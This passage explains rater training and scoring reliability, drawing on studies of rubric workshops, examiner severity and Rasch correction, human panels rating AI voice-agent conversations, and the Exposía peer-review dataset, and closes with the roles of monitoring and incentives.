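In these studies, accuracy means closeness to expert scores, and the trainees have just heard the experts explain how they score. A sceptic could argue that the trainees have only learned to imitate the trainer. In *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, Gorman and Rentsch (2009) acknowledge that few studies had tested the ultimate goal of the training, so they also looked at raters' *schemas*, their mental pictures of good and bad performance.

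Imitation is appropriate when raters stand in for the people who designed the standard, as in Coyne's extension model, because their job is then to match those people's judgements. It becomes a problem if the trainer has misread the standard, or if trainees have memorised verdicts that don't help with new cases.

The missing citations make a better test because they do not depend on the trainer's opinion. In a follow-up study, *Assessing the Assessment*, Lovorn and Rezaei (2011) gave 55 trainee and practising teachers a two-hour workshop on designing and using rubrics, including a discussion of rater biases. Each teacher then marked one of the two globalisation essays. The table compares their average marks with those from the earlier experiment.

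| | Polished essay, no workshop | Polished essay, workshop | Correct essay, no workshop | Correct essay, workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (15 points) | 8.7 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 13.7 |
| Mechanics (10 points) | 7.0 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Total (100 points) | 68.2 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 83.1 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 16.0 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

The teachers took away more than half of the points for citations that did not exist. This is a real gain in adherence to the rubric, whatever the trainers thought of the essay, though 3.8 is still too high. The teachers also agreed with one another more closely, and the correct essay now scored 16 points higher than the polished one.

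The marks for mechanics support the sceptic. The correct essay still had all 20 mistakes, yet its average mark for mechanics rose from 4.5 to 7.2. Better use of the rubric would have kept this mark low and raised the others. The teachers may have learned at the workshop that good markers forgive spelling mistakes, and then forgiven them even on the item meant to penalise them.

Lovorn and Rezaei also did not assign people to the workshop at random, which weakens the comparison. The earlier markers had already graded the same essay without a rubric, so some of them may have stuck to their first impression, whereas the workshop teachers used the rubric from the start.

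### Consistent raters who differ in severity

Training may also produce raters like Manager A, who is consistent but harsh. The correlation between two markers' scores, the usual statistic for comparing them, cannot detect this harshness because it doesn't change when one marker takes a point off every score. Lumley's examiners had correlations between 0.71 and 0.91, so they ranked the texts similarly but may not have given them similar scores. Rezaei and Lovorn used the spread of marks for a single essay partly for this reason.

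*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows how much raters can differ even after agreeing on how to read a rubric. In this study of AI voice agents, three contractors at the software company Salesforce rated recorded conversations on eight five-point scales. Each first scored the same five conversations alone. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements on each scale and settled how to read the unclear parts of the rubric. After the meeting, they scored 209 recordings, including 57 with deliberately added faults. Their average scores still ranged from 3.74 to 4.85 for speech clarity and from 3.66 to 4.78 for audio clarity.

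On speech clarity, the raters did not agree about the order of the recordings either, with an average correlation of 0.01. Sayyad and colleagues argue that chance-corrected statistics look poor because most scores were near the top of the scale, and that the panel agreed in absolute terms on the vast majority of recordings. But their 91 percent figure for speech clarity is how often an AI judge came within one point of the raters' average. All three raters were within one point of each other on only 51 percent of recordings.

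The meeting may still have helped, since the study had no comparison group that went without one. But the raters compared their scores with each other's rather than with an expert's, so they missed the final step of frame-of-reference training. Three people can leave such a meeting agreeing on what the words mean but still disagreeing about how clear speech must be to earn a 5.

A constant difference in severity does little harm if every rater scores every item, because it raises or lowers all the averages equally. If each item goes to one rater, the result depends partly on luck. The Step's organisers had two examiners mark each performance and also corrected for severity with a statistical method called Rasch analysis. In its usual form, the model is

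$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - d - s - f_k.$$

$P_k$ is the probability that a candidate receives score $k$, $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $d$ is the difficulty of the task, $s$ is the examiner's severity, and $f_k$ is how hard it is to move up from $k-1$ to $k$. A computer estimates $s$ from all the scores an examiner has given, and candidates with a harsh examiner then receive a higher result than their raw scores alone would give.

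A single severity score can also be misleading. Examiner 1 was more lenient than Examiner 3 overall but much stricter about relevance. A correction for her overall leniency would lower the results of candidates who wrote about deserving the house, whom she had already marked harshly. The analysis does flag scores that fit the model badly, which is how Lumley found his texts.

### The benefit of the doubt

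Sometimes the organisers tell raters how severe to be. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of research proposals from a computer science course in Darmstadt, along with students' reviews of each other's drafts. Markers scored each proposal on 36 criteria and each review on 24, most of them worth one or two points. The term-time markers met weekly to discuss difficult cases. Because students' grades depended on the scores, these markers were told to resolve any doubt in the student's favour. After the course, a largely different set of markers rescored 55 drafts and 110 reviews. They had the same guidelines, a recorded calibration video and a discussion with the term-time markers, but no instruction to favour the student when in doubt.

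The term-time markers gave proposals an average of 0.16 points more per criterion. Over all 36 criteria, this adds up to almost 6 points out of a maximum of about 44. For reviews, the difference was only 0.02 points per criterion.

The gap on proposals was widest where a marker could easily be in doubt. It was 0.64 points out of 2 on whether the bibliography contained the key literature, but only 0.04 points out of 1 on whether the proposal had a schedule. An instruction about doubtful cases should produce this pattern. But student helpers marked 43 of the 55 drafts during term, while senior staff marked 47 of the 55 afterwards. Senior researchers know the literature better and are more likely to notice a missing paper, so their expertise could also explain the pattern.

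Neither explanation fits the reviews very well. The markers differed in seniority there too, and the instruction seems to have applied to all the grading. Markers may have had fewer doubts to resolve, since more than nine in ten scores were the same on many of the review criteria.

Agreement was low despite the preparation. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, averaged 0.20 for proposals and 0.13 for reviews. Scores this lopsided can lower alpha, as they can kappa. Two of the later markers, who had received the same preparation and instructions, also scored 60 of the reviews independently. Their alpha was again 0.13, so different instructions about doubt cannot be the main reason for the disagreement.

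### Training, monitoring and incentives

One disagreement in Exposía arose because a marker recorded the required metadata as missing from 11 of the 55 drafts, although every proposal contained it. Zyska and colleagues put this down to a training or interpretation error. Better training might have prevented it, and *monitoring* (checking raters' work as they do it) would have caught it quickly with just a few drafts whose correct answers were known.

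Training has by far the best experimental support of the usual ways to improve ratings, and frame-of-reference training has the most support of any kind of training. None of the studies here varied only the amount of monitoring, so they cannot show whether raters work more carefully when someone checks them. Even if they don't, monitoring lets organisers correct a harsh examiner's scores or retrain a marker who has misread a criterion. But it can also encourage bad habits. Lumley reports that Charney, in 1984, listed monitoring and peer pressure among the conditions for reliable marking, but believed that markers could be reliable only if they read quickly and superficially.

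There is the least evidence on incentives. None of these studies paid raters more for accurate scores or penalised them for inaccurate ones. A manager often has a reason to give a false rating, such as avoiding an argument with someone she works with every day or getting that person a pay rise. Frame-of-reference training can teach her that the right score is 2, but she may still write down 4. Someone who rates a stranger's performance in an experiment has no such motive, so training may improve accuracy less in real appraisals than in experiments.

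A bonus for accuracy would help only if the employer could measure accuracy. It would be safer to base the bonus on how often raters match gold labels than on how often they agree with each other, because agreement can reward a shared preference for long answers.
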